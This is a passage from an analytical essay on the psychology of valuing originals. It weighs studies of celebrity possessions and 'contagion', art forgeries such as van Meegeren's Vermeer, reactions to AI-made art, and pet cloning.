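Participants valued celebrities' possessions more than those of people they knew, and moral people's possessions more than immoral people's. Chan and colleagues calculated that morality accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in how much people valued the items, and fame for 5 per cent. Morality also had a large effect on how much participants wanted contact, while fame mainly affected perceived demand. Newman and colleagues concluded that contagion is the critical factor, that demand plays some part, and that association does not matter much.

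The measures don't support such a firm conclusion. Wanting to hug someone is very close to liking them, and wanting to hold a watch is close to wanting to own it, so it isn't surprising that these ratings rose and fell with the value people put on the items. A person could want to hug George Clooney without believing that anything of him remains in his gloves. Chan and colleagues renamed the measure "desire for physical contact" because they thought "contagion" did not describe it well. They also say that the analysis linking the three explanations to value was correlational and found weak effects or none.

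Newman and colleagues argue against association because it would leave the belongings of hated people with no value. Yet the possessions of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sold for about $190,000. This argument works only if people want only pleasant reminders. Someone fascinated by crime might buy Kaczynski's things because they bring his crimes to mind.

The experiment shows that an owner needn't be famous to affect an object's value. People preferred the gloves of a good acquaintance to those of a bad one, and this is closer to the case of a husband's ring than celebrity auctions are.

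### The sweater that stayed in its box

The second experiment is stronger because the researchers varied the amount of contact themselves. They asked 455 people to name either their favourite living celebrity or a living person they considered evil, and to imagine bidding on eBay for a sweater that this person had owned. Participants rated how pleasant the sweater would be to wear, and how willing they would be to buy it compared with an identical used sweater that the person had not owned.

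They then learned more about the sweater and gave both ratings again. Some read that the sweater had been a gift, and that it was one of the owner's favourites and often worn. Others read that the owner had never worn it or even opened the box. The rest read nothing about contact, but learned either that they could easily resell the sweater or that they probably could not.

Among people who had named someone they admired, hearing that the sweater had stayed in its box lowered willingness to buy by an average of 1.58 points. Hearing that the celebrity wore it often raised willingness by only 0.32, presumably because participants had already assumed that the celebrity wore it. With a despised owner the pattern reversed, as contagion predicts. Willingness fell by 0.33 if the owner had worn the sweater and rose by 0.43 if not, but Chan and colleagues note that this difference was not statistically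 significant.

Good resale prospects also made people more willing to buy from either sort of owner, but did not reliably change how pleasant they expected the sweater to be to wear. Contact clearly changed that expectation for both sorts of owner. People thus seem to separate what a sweater would be like to wear from what it would be worth to own. For despised owners, resale explains willingness to buy better than contact does. The online casino GoldenPalace.com might be an extreme example of a buyer motivated by money. Science News' *Bieber fever and other contagions reveal some things about fame* reports that it bought a lock of Justin Bieber's hair and William Shatner's kidney stone, presumably because people will pay to see them.

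It is less clear that contact made admired celebrities' sweaters desirable. A sweater that a celebrity loved and often wore has also been part of her life, whereas one that stayed in its box has almost no history with her. A fan who cares only about history would therefore give the same answers as a fan who believes in contagion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a sweater that mattered to the celebrity but never touched her, such as one she knitted for her son while wearing gloves, or one she wore but didn't care about, such as one she tried on in a shop.

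Newman and colleagues also found that the effect of contact depended on how sensitive people were to contagion. One of the three statements in their sensitivity questionnaire was about refusing soup stirred with a washed flyswatter. But another was about chocolate shaped like dog faeces, which has touched nothing unpleasant. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure general squeamishness.

### Kennedy, Monroe and Madoff at auction

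In *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, Newman and Bloom (2014) examined what buyers had actually paid. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity*, they collected prices for 1,297 items connected with President Kennedy, 288 with Marilyn Monroe and 489 with Bernard Madoff, who had run an enormous investment fraud. The lots included furniture, jewellery, books and tableware.

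Auction houses seldom know whether an owner touched an item, so three people who did not know the hypothesis rated how much contact they thought there had been, on a scale from one to eight. Kennedy, for example, would probably have handled a fork often and a wall decoration hardly at all. Newman and Bloom compared these ratings with how far each price exceeded the auction house's estimate, which accounts for the fact that a necklace costs more than a fork regardless of who owned it.

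Items with higher contact ratings beat their estimates by more if they had belonged to Kennedy or Monroe. Madoff's belongings showed a slight trend the other way, which is hard to explain by resale value alone. If buyers expected other collectors to pay more for intimate belongings, contact should have raised the price of a fraudster's watch too, unless buyers also expected those collectors to find his watch repellent.

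The study shows that contact and price are correlated, but not that contact is the cause. Things that people handle every day also tend to reveal more about their lives. A buyer can more easily imagine Kennedy at breakfast from his fork than from a picture in his hallway. Auctioneers may also be worse at guessing what collectors will pay for a fork than for a cabinet. A winning bid comes from one of the keenest people in the room, so it is weak evidence of how most people feel.

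The effect of contact disappeared for items that sold for more than $10,000. Smithsonian magazine suggests that people are less prone to magical thinking when they make a serious investment. Another possible explanation is that these items, which were mostly jewellery, had contact ratings too similar for an effect to show.

Buyers may value celebrities' belongings for different reasons. *Proximal and Contagious Indexicality* (2012), which draws on filmed interviews with people at sales of these belongings, distinguishes those who display an object from those who use it as the celebrity did. Someone who puts Monroe's lipstick in a glass case can be satisfied with its history, while someone who wears it may well care more that it touched her lips.

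### Sterilising the sweater and forbidding its resale

Newman and Bloom also manipulated the supposed residue directly in an experiment. They asked 435 people how much they would bid for a sweater that had belonged to a celebrity they admired or one they despised. Some participants learned that professionals had sterilised the sweater. Others learned that handlers had moved it to the auction house, or that the buyer could never resell it.

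| What happened to the sweater | Admired owner | Despised owner |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals sterilised it | Bids 14.5% lower | Bids 17.2% higher |
| Handlers moved it | Little change | Bids 9.4% higher |
| The buyer could never resell it | Bids 8.9% lower | A similar effect |

The best experimental evidence for contagion is that people paid less for an admired owner's sweater after it was sterilised, but more for a despised owner's. Sterilising a sweater doesn't change who owned it or whom it brings to mind, so neither explains these effects. Squeamishness about used clothes could explain the higher price for the despised owner's sweater, but it should have raised the price of the admired owner's too.

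An interest in history could explain part of the result. If sterilising removed a trace of make-up from Monroe's collar, a collector might regret losing evidence that she wore the sweater. But nobody who cared only about history would pay extra to have Madoff's traces removed. To want that, a buyer must either believe that something bad is in the wool or feel a disgust that has the same effect as that belief.

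The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Let P be what people bid for the untreated sweater and b what they would pay for an ordinary one. The celebrity then adds P − b, and a 14.5 per cent fall in the bid removes this share of what the celebrity added:

0.145P / (P − b)

Suppose a sweater would sell for $20 without its connection to a celebrity. If people bid $100 for it, sterilising it removes 18 per cent of the value the celebrity added. If they bid only $25, sterilising it removes 73 per cent. So we can't tell from the percentage fall in price alone whether contact accounts for most of a celebrity's effect on price or only a little of it.

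The average bid for an admired owner's sweater was still 91.1 per cent as high when resale was banned, so resale can't be the main reason for these bids. Smithsonian magazine takes the smaller effect of the ban to mean that people valued the essence more than the money. That goes too far, because the ban makes no difference to a person who never meant to sell.

In Newman and Bloom's experiment, a few handlers reversed some of the loss in a sweater's value from a hated owner, but almost none of the gain from a loved one. This is odd, because if new people's touch dilutes the old owner's essence, it should have lowered bids for admired celebrities' sweaters as well as raising them for despised ones. The result also fits poorly with Nemeroff and Rozin's work, in which negative contagion was more common than positive and faded very slowly.

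Sterilisation also affects only what cleaning can remove. People often have their wedding rings cleaned, presumably without worrying that this will remove a trace of their spouse. So the idea that owners leave a residue on their possessions may explain bids for a film star's sweater better than it explains attachment to a wedding ring.

### New parts and low serial numbers

If a celebrity's essence stays in an object, it might remain where the celebrity touched it or spread through the whole object. Marchak and Hall (2017), in *Transforming Celebrity Objects*, tested this by asking people what celebrities' belongings were worth after changes to the objects' parts or material. The objects kept their extra value only if their current parts or material had been in direct contact with the celebrity. Marchak and Hall conclude that people think of the essence as a residue on the object rather than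 a germ that can spread to new parts.

Suppose someone replaces the neck of Elvis's guitar, then the body, and finally the strings and pegs. On the germ view, the finished guitar would be as valuable as before because each new part would pick up something of Elvis from the old ones, but on the residue view it would lose its value as the old parts were removed.

Their finding also suggests that a possession can lose its celebrity value while remaining the same object. Most people in the 22-country study thought that John's rowboat was still Drifter after he had replaced every plank. If Drifter had belonged to Elvis, Marchak and Hall's results suggest that the same people might accept the repaired boat as his but pay no more for it than for any other boat. This is a problem for the idea that people value a celebrity's possession only because it is the very object the celebrity owned. The results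 are still consistent with an interest in history, because Elvis never used the new planks.

Other research suggests an explanation besides touch. Chan and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Smith, Newman and Dhar on the preference for early serial numbers. The original pressing of the Beatles' *White Album* had about three million numbered copies, and those with low numbers sell for more. People saw low-numbered products as closer to their origin and preferred them even when the amount of physical contact was the same. The researchers call this temporal contagion, the idea that an object made earlier has more of its creator's essence.

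A low number is attractive for simpler reasons. Even among three million copies, there is only one number 5, and collectors know that other collectors want it. An early copy also has a slightly different history, since it left the factory earlier. The idea of essence adds little to these explanations unless people expect an early copy to differ from a late one in some further way.

Researchers have also extended contagion to cases without touch. Stavrova and colleagues report that people think an object can take on the essence of someone who designed it but never touched it, and they distinguish this from both ordinary contagion and mere association. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that being near a source of contamination can be enough to affect an object, and that a composer's intentions can contaminate a piece of music. These findings are hard to reconcile with Marchak and Hall's, in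 which touch was essential, though people may have different beliefs about designers and owners. If an essence can pass by touch, nearness, intention and date of manufacture, almost any link between a person and an object will count as contagion, and the theory will predict little, if anything, that an interest in history does not.

One exception would be if people expected the object to have a practical effect. Chan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kramer and Block in which people believed that using objects touched by star athletes would improve their own athletic ability. But Marchak's later research with children found little belief that a champion's racquet improves a player's tennis, so the belief may be too uncommon to explain the market for memorabilia.

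### Priming, imaginary bids and a replication

In their third experiment, Newman and colleagues tried to activate the idea of contagion without participants noticing. They report that this changed people's willingness to buy celebrities' possessions. Such an effect would be good evidence, because participants could not have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But Chan and colleagues note that the effects were much weaker than in the other two experiments, and that attempts to repeat similar studies of "social" priming have mostly failed. The result deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

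The other experiments have the opposite fault, because participants could easily guess what was being tested. In the second experiment, people who read about the unopened box also read that "this item has never had any physical contact with them". Participants also didn't have to pay for the sweaters, so anyone who had guessed the hypothesis could support it for free. Imaginary bids may be too high, but that alone wouldn't spoil a comparison between two sweaters. The auctions avoid this problem, since the buyers spent their own money and did not know that psychologists would study their bids.

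Chan and colleagues have planned a larger test of the first two experiments. It is a registered report, in which reviewers judge the methods before the researchers collect data, so that a disappointing result cannot count against publication. Chambers accepted the plan in principle in May 2025. It calls for 1,200 Americans to each complete both experiments. Chan and colleagues will call the replication successful if both experiments show effects in the original direction, and mixed if only one does. They do not appear to have published results yet.

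One reviewer recommended against repeating the 2011 study because few researchers had followed it up, and another wanted a better reason for repeating it than the finding's importance in the literature. Chambers replied that Peer Community in Registered Reports, the peer-review platform that handled the plan, does not judge plans on the importance of the question. The first objection seems misplaced, since Chan and colleagues count 388 citations of the study and know of no published attempt to repeat it directly.

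The replication adds a question about how much people would like to meet the person on a video call. If people want a call with an admired celebrity as much as a handshake, the original measure probably captured admiration rather than a wish for touch. The plan is less useful for studying despised owners. According to an earlier draft, the study would need 2,088 people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the effect of contact on willingness to buy despised owners' sweaters, if that effect is as small as it was in 2011. The plan also leaves out sterilisation, so the strongest experimental evidence for contagion would still come from 435 people's responses to an imaginary sweater.

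## Why forgeries and machine-made works are valued less

A celebrity can make a sweater valuable just by wearing it, but an artist makes the work that people pay for. People who want an original painting may therefore admire what the artist did, as well as want something the artist touched. Forgeries help separate these motives, because people can think much less of a painting once they learn it is forged, even though the canvas hasn't changed.

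### Van Meegeren's Vermeer

In 1937 a buyer paid a fortune for *The Disciples at Emmaus*, which experts believed was by the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Johannes Vermeer. Its value plummeted when people learned that the forger Han van Meegeren had painted it (Jarrett, 2012, *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*). A picture can also sell for little when buyers don't know who made it. Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy* describes a New York street vendor who offered canvases by the graffiti artist Banksy to passers-by who didn't know whose they were. After four hours he made his first sale, two canvases at $30 each, though each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market.

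Van Meegeren invented the composition of *The Disciples at Emmaus* and imitated Vermeer's style rather than copying an existing picture, so the painting was unique both before and after he was exposed. It no longer counted as one of the few surviving Vermeers, but that matters only to people who already care whether Vermeer painted it. Rarity therefore can't explain the painting's loss of value. People had learned that Vermeer never touched theAI-free canvas, that the work was not his achievement, and that it was part of a fraud. Any of these might have put them off, and investors had a further reason to sell if, as Adler argues, the market ties a work's price to its author.

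The philosopher Denis Dutton thought that people value the achievement behind a work. According to a summary quoted in a seminar report by a-n, a British artists' organisation, he held that people assess even a still painting as the end point of a performance. Listeners who admire a pianist's speed will think less of her if they learn that an engineer sped up the tape, even though the recording sounds the same. Similarly, a van Meegeren forgery misrepresents what its painter achieved, because Vermeer had to develop the style that van Meegeren could study in finished Vermeers. On Dutton's view, even an honest copy is the result of a lesser performance.

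A more famous idea about copies is the critic Walter Benjamin's argument, from the 1930s, that mechanical reproduction weakens an artwork's "aura", or unique presence. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* notes that his argument has become a kind of common wisdom. But van Meegeren's forgery had as unique a presence as any Vermeer. Aura seems to combine an object's rarity with its history, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether people miss the rarity or the history in a copy.

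Other kinds of work lack only some of what the forgery lacked.

| Work | Artist's touch | Creative act | Only one? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine Vermeer | Yes | Vermeer's | Yes | No |
| Van Meegeren's "Vermeer" | Not Vermeer's | Van Meegeren's, in a borrowed style | Yes | Yes |
| Artist's own copy of his painting | Yes | The artist repeats his own work | No | No |
| Assistant's authorised copy | No | The assistant repeats the artist's work | No | No |
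| AI image with an honest label | No | Disputed | Until someone copies it | No |

### Paintings, sculptures and furniture

George Newman and Paul Bloom compared the creative act with physical contact as reasons for valuing originals in the five experiments of *Art and authenticity* (2012). Participants read about an original object and a duplicate, with the type of object and how the duplicate came about varied. According to a-n, participants consistently thought a duplicate artwork was worth less than the original, but did not think this of other artefacts.

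In an experiment Jarrett describes, 180 people saw two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and half read that the second artist had copied the first one's painting. Everyone read that only one of each painting existed. People who read about the coincidence gave the two paintings similar values, while those who read about the copying gave the copy an especially low value and the first painting an especially high one.

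These results support the achievement explanation. In both versions of the story, each artist had touched his own canvas and the paintings were equally rare. The versions differed only in whether the second artist had thought of the picture himself. An essence theorist might reply that a copyist puts less of himself into his work, but then "essence" would mean much the same as creative contribution. An explanation based on honesty is harder to rule out, since some participants may have thought that copying another artist's picture was a kind of theft.

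Two other experiments concerned the artist's physical contact with the work. In *The duality of art* (2013), Newman reports that people judged an authorised reproduction by an artist's assistant to be worth substantially less than one by the artist himself. They didn't make this distinction for comparable objects that weren't art. Neither reproduction involved deception, so dishonesty can't explain the difference. But the two reproductions differ both in who touched them and in whose skill produced them, so the result fits the essence and achievement explanations equally well.

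The final experiment was designed to separate the effect of touch from that of effort. Its 256 participants read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. In some versions the maker worked mainly with his hands, and in others he relied on machinery, but the total effort was the same. Working by hand made the sculpture much more valuable but made far less difference to the furniture. The benefit for sculpture was also much larger when there was only one original than when there were 100.

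This is the best evidence for essence in the five experiments, but it isn't conclusive. If a maker's essence enters whatever he handles, the furniture should have gained value too, unless people don't care about a craftsman's essence, though they do seem to care about a celebrity's fork. Contagion also has trouble explaining the effect of the number of originals. Nemeroff and Rozin found that people think a brief touch can pass on a whole essence, in which case a sculptor could pass his to a hundred bronzes as easily as to one. Someone interested in achievement could prefer the handmade bronze because the sculptor controlled every detail of its surface, whereas some details of the other might have been determined by a machine.

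Newman combines the two explanations. He suggests that people see an artwork as an extension of the artist, through the artist's intentions and physical touch, and that both are part of the work's essence. This proposal fits all five experiments, but because it counts the artist's achievement as part of the essence, the experiments no longer distinguish the two theories.

Bertamini and Blakemore mention that the philosopher Gregory Currie has argued that a copy can be as aesthetically valuable as its original. Currie finds contagion too illogical an explanation. At the seminar that a-n describes, he proposed instead that a work contains evidence of how its artist made it and thought about it. This explains well why a painting is better than a poster, which shows no brushstrokes. But a perfect duplicate would have every brushstroke of the original. A viewer could object only that its strokes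 don't record anyone's decisions, which is a fact about the duplicate's history.

### Tapestries the artist never wove

Newman and Bloom asked what works were worth, so participants may have been guessing what other people would pay. In *The Vanity of Small Differences*, Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) asked about artistic quality instead. They surveyed 286 visitors to a Leeds exhibition of six tapestries by the British artist Grayson Perry. Perry had designed the tapestries on a computer, and a firm in Flanders wove eight copies of each on computer-operated looms, taking about five hours per copy.

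Visitors rated each tapestry and indicated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as that it contained "the true essence of Grayson Perry". For each extra point of agreement, ratings of artistic quality were about a quarter of a point higher. Believing that the tapestries were rare did not reliably predict ratings. In an online version with 199 Americans, both beliefs predicted ratings, so rarity may matter less when people see the work in person.

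Liao and colleagues call the belief in Perry's essence "contagion", but Perry did not make the tapestries by hand. Visitors who learned about the looms before answering still averaged 4.90 on the essence statements, compared with 5.19 for those who learned afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Some visitors ignored the instructions and turned back to earlier pages, which may have obscured the difference. Evidently, people say a work contains an artist's essence even when they know a machine made it. They may mean that it expresses his ideas, or they may like the tapestries and agree with anything flattering about them.

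In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) develop the idea of expression into a rival theory. They propose that people value an artwork because its creator controlled how one particular expression took form in one particular object. Their example is *Soda Can*, a marble sculpture by Robin Antar. If Antar made three different clay models and had assistants or machines carve each in marble, each carving would embody its own expression. If a machine carved three marbles from one clay model, they would share a single expression, and each should be worth less. If she carved three marbles by hand from one model, each would again embody its own expression, because she would have shaped it afresh.

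Kreuzbauer and colleagues report six experiments in which this mechanism affected the value of symbolic objects but not functional ones. Touch, scarcity and creative performance could not explain the effect. Their theory explains Perry's tapestries less easily, since eight identical copies share one design. It is also closer to Dutton's view than they suggest, because it bases an object's value on the maker's control over it. That makes it a theory about what the maker did, and it doesn't require any trace of the maker to remain in the object.

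They also distinguish art from objects such as a childhood toy or Kennedy's briefcase, which people value for their association with something or someone of worth. The wedding ring is like the toy and the briefcase. Its owner doesn't treasure it as the jeweller's achievement, and she would presumably refuse a better ring by a better jeweller. Achievement can therefore explain much of the preference for original art, but not her preference for her own ring.

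### Whether a copy is the same work

The experiments so far measured how good or valuable people think a work is. *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?* (Newman, Bartels and Smith, 2014) instead examines whether people think a copy is still the same work. In the first study, 37 undergraduates read about a college student who made either an artwork or a tool. Then either he or someone else with his permission made an exact duplicate, and the original was gone for good.

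Participants were less willing to accept a duplicate as a continuation of the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool. *Study finds 'magical contagion' spreads creator's essence to pieces, adding value* (2014), a University of Chicago release, reports that they were more willing to accept a duplicate artwork if the original artist had made it, whereas for tools it didn't matter who made the duplicate. The Yale Daily News reports that artworks fell between people and tools. The causal continuer theory can accommodate the difference if people demand a closer connection for artworks than for tools, but it doesn't explain why they should.

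The second study looked for the reason. Its 303 adults read about a painting called *Dawn*, and Hyperallergic describes three details that varied between them:

| Detail | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The artist painted it with his own hands over several weeks | An assistant painted it on his instructions |
| Creativity | He put a lot of thought into the design | A different artist had created the design |
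| Attachment | He thought it one of his finest achievements | He made it for a hotel lobby and considered it a sell-out |

Mould then damaged the painting, and the gallery hired another artist to duplicate it before destroying the original. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the duplicate was *Dawn*. Only the first artist's contact with the original had a strong effect. People were more likely to deny that the duplicate was *Dawn* if he had painted the original himself.

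Some participants' explanations sound like a belief in essences. One person wrote, "It is a copy, it has no soul," and another objected that the artist's hands had not touched the duplicate. Whether the artist had borrowed the design did not make much difference, which also counts against the achievement explanation, since borrowing it should have made the original less of an achievement and so less of a loss.

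But the contact detail also changed who had painted the picture. Someone who thinks of *Dawn* as a painting by this artist's hand has an ordinary reason to say that another painter's version isn't it. If an assistant painted the first version, a second painter only replaces the assistant. One participant gave nearly this reason, writing that the duplicate was not missing "the element of him being the painter". So the study supports the view that people care more about whether the artist painted the picture than whether he designed it, but it doesn't show whether they think his hand left something behind. Nobody said what the duplicate was worth, and a person might think that a copy isn't *Dawn* and still be happy to hang it on her wall, so the result can't settle why people pay less for copies.

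### Children's objections to a fake

Children who have not yet learned about the art market might reveal what people object to in a forgery. In *How Children's Mentalistic Theory Widens their Conception of Pictorial Possibilities*, Gilli, Ruggi and colleagues (2016) interviewed 30 Italian children, with ten in each age group (five, eight and ten). They showed them Vermeer's *The Milkmaid* and van Meegeren's *Supper at Emmaus*, and explained how van Meegeren had imitated Vermeer's style and pretended to be him.

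All 30 children said that a museum should show originals and that a fake was worth less, but the interviewer had just told them that the forgery had lost its monetary value. When asked what was wrong with a fake, 23 said it was cheating to copy what others had made. The other seven, all aged eight or ten, said that a forger doesn't prove his own ability and creativity. None of the children mentioned the loss of money.

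The five-year-olds objected to the lie without caring much who had painted the picture. All ten called faking cheating, yet nine also said a famous artist's work was worth no more than an unknown person's, and nine said beauty was the only thing that mattered in judging art. Among the ten-year-olds, by contrast, nine thought it extremely important to know who made a work. When asked why they wouldn't hang a fake in a museum, most five-year-olds said it was wrong to cheat visitors, while most eight-year-olds said the public might lose trust in the museum.

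These answers support the honesty explanation and, to a lesser extent, the achievement explanation, since a child who mentions copying at school may mean that a cheat takes credit for someone else's work. The answers can all be explained without an essence. But the interviewers had stressed van Meegeren's deception, and the researchers sorted the reasons into only two categories, so a few mentions of Vermeer's touch might not appear in the results. Honesty also can't explain why adults pay less for an authorised copy made by an assistant.

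### The same picture with a different maker

Generative AI lets researchers run a new kind of test. They can show people the same image and say that either a person or a machine made it, so that only viewers' beliefs about its origin differ. In *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) argues that AI art disappoints several expectations at once, because people look for a person's touch, effort and creative performance and can't easily find any of them. If so, researchers can't tell from the label's effect alone which of the three people miss.

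Labeling a work as AI-made does less damage than exposing van Meegeren's forgeries did. De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) combines 191 effect sizes from studies published between January 2017 and September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*. Across 27 studies, knowing that AI was involved had small negative effects on viewers' emotions and evaluations. It also had a small negative effect on how they perceived the works, though that result comes from only six studies.

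In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) found that people significantly preferred unlabelled AI-made images to human-made ones, although a separate group could tell them apart better than chance. So the lower ratings for labelled AI art needn't come from anything wrong with the pictures.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, tested whether an AI label affects how much people like a picture through a quick reaction or through reflection. They chose 94 AI-made paintings that people could not reliably identify as AI-made, then told participants that some were by humans. The AI label lowered liking mainly when participants were led to reflect on the pictures, and had a much smaller effect when they had to remember a four-digit number while looking.

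In a further experiment, curatorial descriptions of about 30 words narrowed the gap between the labels, mainly by making the pictures more interesting rather than more immediately pleasant. A description can help a viewer find meaning in a picture, but it can't add an artist's touch. Both results therefore fit achievement and expression better than contagion, which people often feel at once and can't argue themselves out of. They are also consistent with moral objections, such as to training AI on artists' work without consent, since those take a moment to think of too.

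### Loving AI art by mistake

Outside the laboratory, people often have to guess who made a picture. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. The median participant got 60 per cent right. At the end, most participants named their favourite picture.

People thought their own favourite was by a human 76.6 per cent of the time, while others thought so of the same pictures 54.6 per cent of the time. To allow for differences between people and between pictures, Chen and colleagues used the model

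H = βF + a + g + e

People were an estimated 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after accounting for how readily each person calls pictures human and how human each picture looks to everyone. The difference was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, so people weren't just recognising famous paintings.

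Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80 per cent of those believed that a human had made it. Like van Meegeren's admirers, they were mistaken about who had made the work they admired. Nobody asked them whether they still loved the picture after learning that AI had made it.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Participants chose their favourite after making all their guesses about who made the pictures, so the first explanation is possible. In an experiment on poems that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author, and they were still 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human wrote it for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale. This fits the second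 explanation better, though readers may already have been forming a view of the author as they read.

Neither direction separates essence from achievement as an explanation. Someone who thinks that a picture they find moving must have a human maker may sense a soul in it, or may doubt that a machine could paint so well. But the finding does show that people can dislike AI art in general and still love particular examples, as long as they mistake them for human work.

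### How creators see their own work

Creators know how they made a work, so their judgments don't depend on a label or a guess. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) ran three experiments with 651 people in total. In the first two, 201 Americans and 250 Britons who regularly used AI each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and rated both on seven-point scales.

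People felt less authentic about work they had made with AI, with average ratings of 4.95 against 6.14 in the American study and 4.97 against 6.21 in the British one. The British participants also rated each work on love, effort, uniqueness, quality and expense.

| British creators' ratings | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Uniqueness | 5.42 | 4.21 |
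| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Expensiveness | 3.19 | 2.83 |

Love also explained more of the difference in authenticity than any other rating. In a statistical model containing all five ratings, it accounted for 0.51 points of the 1.24-point gap, compared with 0.16 for effort. Carson and colleagues link this to contagion and to earlier research by Fuchs and others, who found that buyers prefer handmade products partly because they think the products contain the maker's love.

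The result is evidence against the idea that people value only hard work. It is weaker evidence that they see an essence in what they make. Writing was among the most common kinds of work people recalled, and a writer touches the same keyboard with or without AI, so physical contact is unlikely to explain the gap. People who agree that a poem "contains love" may just mean that they cared about it while writing it.

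Deception doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Creators felt guiltier about their AI-assisted work, but average guilt among the British creators was still only 1.84 out of 7, compared with 1.41 for work they had made alone.

The larger problem is that each person was comparing two different works. People may use AI for a newsletter but write a wedding speech themselves, in which case they cared more about the speech before they started. Randomly assigning people to do the same task with or without AI would remove this difference, but asking them to recall both kinds of work does not.

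## Cloned pets, copied people and altered AI companions

A ring has no memories or habits, so there is little to value in it besides its looks and its history. A dog also has a character and remembers its owner. Someone who loves a pet, a spouse or even a chatbot might be attached to how it looks and behaves, to the memories they share, or to that particular individual, whose life has continued unbroken since they met. These normally go together, but when someone clones a pet or a company changes a chatbot, some can be kept while others are lost.

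| Case | Looks and behaviour | Memories | Continuous history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a person or animal | Same | Same, though many people doubt it | No |
| Clone of a dead pet | Partly alike | None | No |
| Husband of a woman with the Capgras delusion | Same | Same | Yes, though she denies it |
| AI companion after an update | Changed | Often kept | Same account, altered model |
| AI companion moved to another service | Partly alike | Copied records | Users disagree |

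### The hamster in the machine

Hood and colleagues studied whether five- and six-year-olds think copying an animal's body also copies its memories. Hood describes the procedure in HuffPost. Children first watched a copying machine, much like the one in the blanket study, apparently copy some toys. They then met a live hamster. The experimenters said it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth, none of which the children could see. They also whispered the child's name in its ear, showed it the child's drawing and asked the child to tickle it. The machine then seemed to copy the hamster, but the second hamster was a lookalike from the same litter that the experimenters had hidden.

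About a third of the children said that the machine had failed and that the second hamster had none of the first one's properties. The rest were more likely to think it had the marble, the heart and the tooth than memories of the name, the drawing or the tickling. They were more willing to believe that a copied digital camera contained the events the original had recorded, so they didn't simply think that machines can't copy information. When the first hamster had a name, children were even less likely to think that the second one shared its memories.

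Hood takes this as evidence that young children already separate minds from bodies and think of animals as unique individuals. But the children may have denied the second hamster's memories just because they knew which hamster they had tickled, and a hamster can't remember being tickled unless someone has tickled it. A camera, by contrast, can hold pictures of a party where it was never used. A name would also make the first hamster easier to keep track of. On either interpretation, the children were asked what the second hamster had and knew, not which hamster they would rather keep.

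Adults give similar answers about people. According to *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, they say that a replica of someone's body would keep a scar but not the person's knowledge and beliefs. So a woman who turned down an exact copy of her husband might be assuming that it wouldn't know her. If so, her refusal wouldn't show that she wants that particular man regardless of his qualities and memories.

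*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* recounts a case without this doubt, imagined by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A soldier's superiors have chosen him for a mission that means certain death. They will let him have a replica made first, and he must decide before the copying whether he or the replica will go. The replica will be as dutiful as he is, so it will obey. McMahan suggests that most people would send the replica. That fits De Freitas and Rips's finding that few people identify with a copy of themselves while the original is alive, but it is still a guess about what people would do. The case is also about self-preservation, and a soldier could want to save himself without thinking that his wife had any reason to prefer him to the replica.

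### What a cloned pet inherits

Nobody can make a perfect duplicate of a dog, but several companies have offered to clone one. Viagen, a Texas company, grows new cells from a tissue sample. Technicians use the DNA in such cells to produce an embryo, which a surrogate mother carries. The clone is born with the original dog's genome but none of its memories or experiences.

Cloning a pet costs about $50,000, according to *You can clone your pet—but it won't have the same personality* (Balzer Vigil, 2026). Kinship's *74% of Gen Z Says They’d Pay to Clone Their Dog* gives the same price for a Viagen dog or cat and $80,000 for a horse, with a waiting list for all three. Customers pay in two instalments, and the company promises a refund if the cloning fails, according to Money Digest's *How Much It Costs To Clone A Dog*.

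Researchers have done only a few small studies of how closely clones resemble the original in character, and none of cats. Balzer Vigil describes a 2025 study in which cloned miniature pigs were much alike in activity but not in boldness. In a 2017 study, cloned puppies had steadier temperaments over time than other puppies, but they differed in curiosity and in how they behaved when afraid. James Serpell, an emeritus professor of animal welfare, compares clones to identical twins, who grow up into distinct people. According to dvm360, Viagen itself calls a clone an "identical twin separated in time". Viagen's website also offers a new companion with "the same genetic identity", which a grieving owner could easily take to mean more than a matching genome.

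Grief seems to be a common motive. A ViaGen representative told FOX 7 Austin's *Cedar Park company ViaGen cloning favorite pets* that many clients get in touch when a pet is terminally ill or has died, and that the service gives them hope of "maybe not completely losing that pet". Kinship cites a survey of 1,900 American dog owners in which half said they would clone their dog if they could and 10 per cent said there was no limit to what they would pay, though probably few of them were facing a $50,000 bill when they answered.

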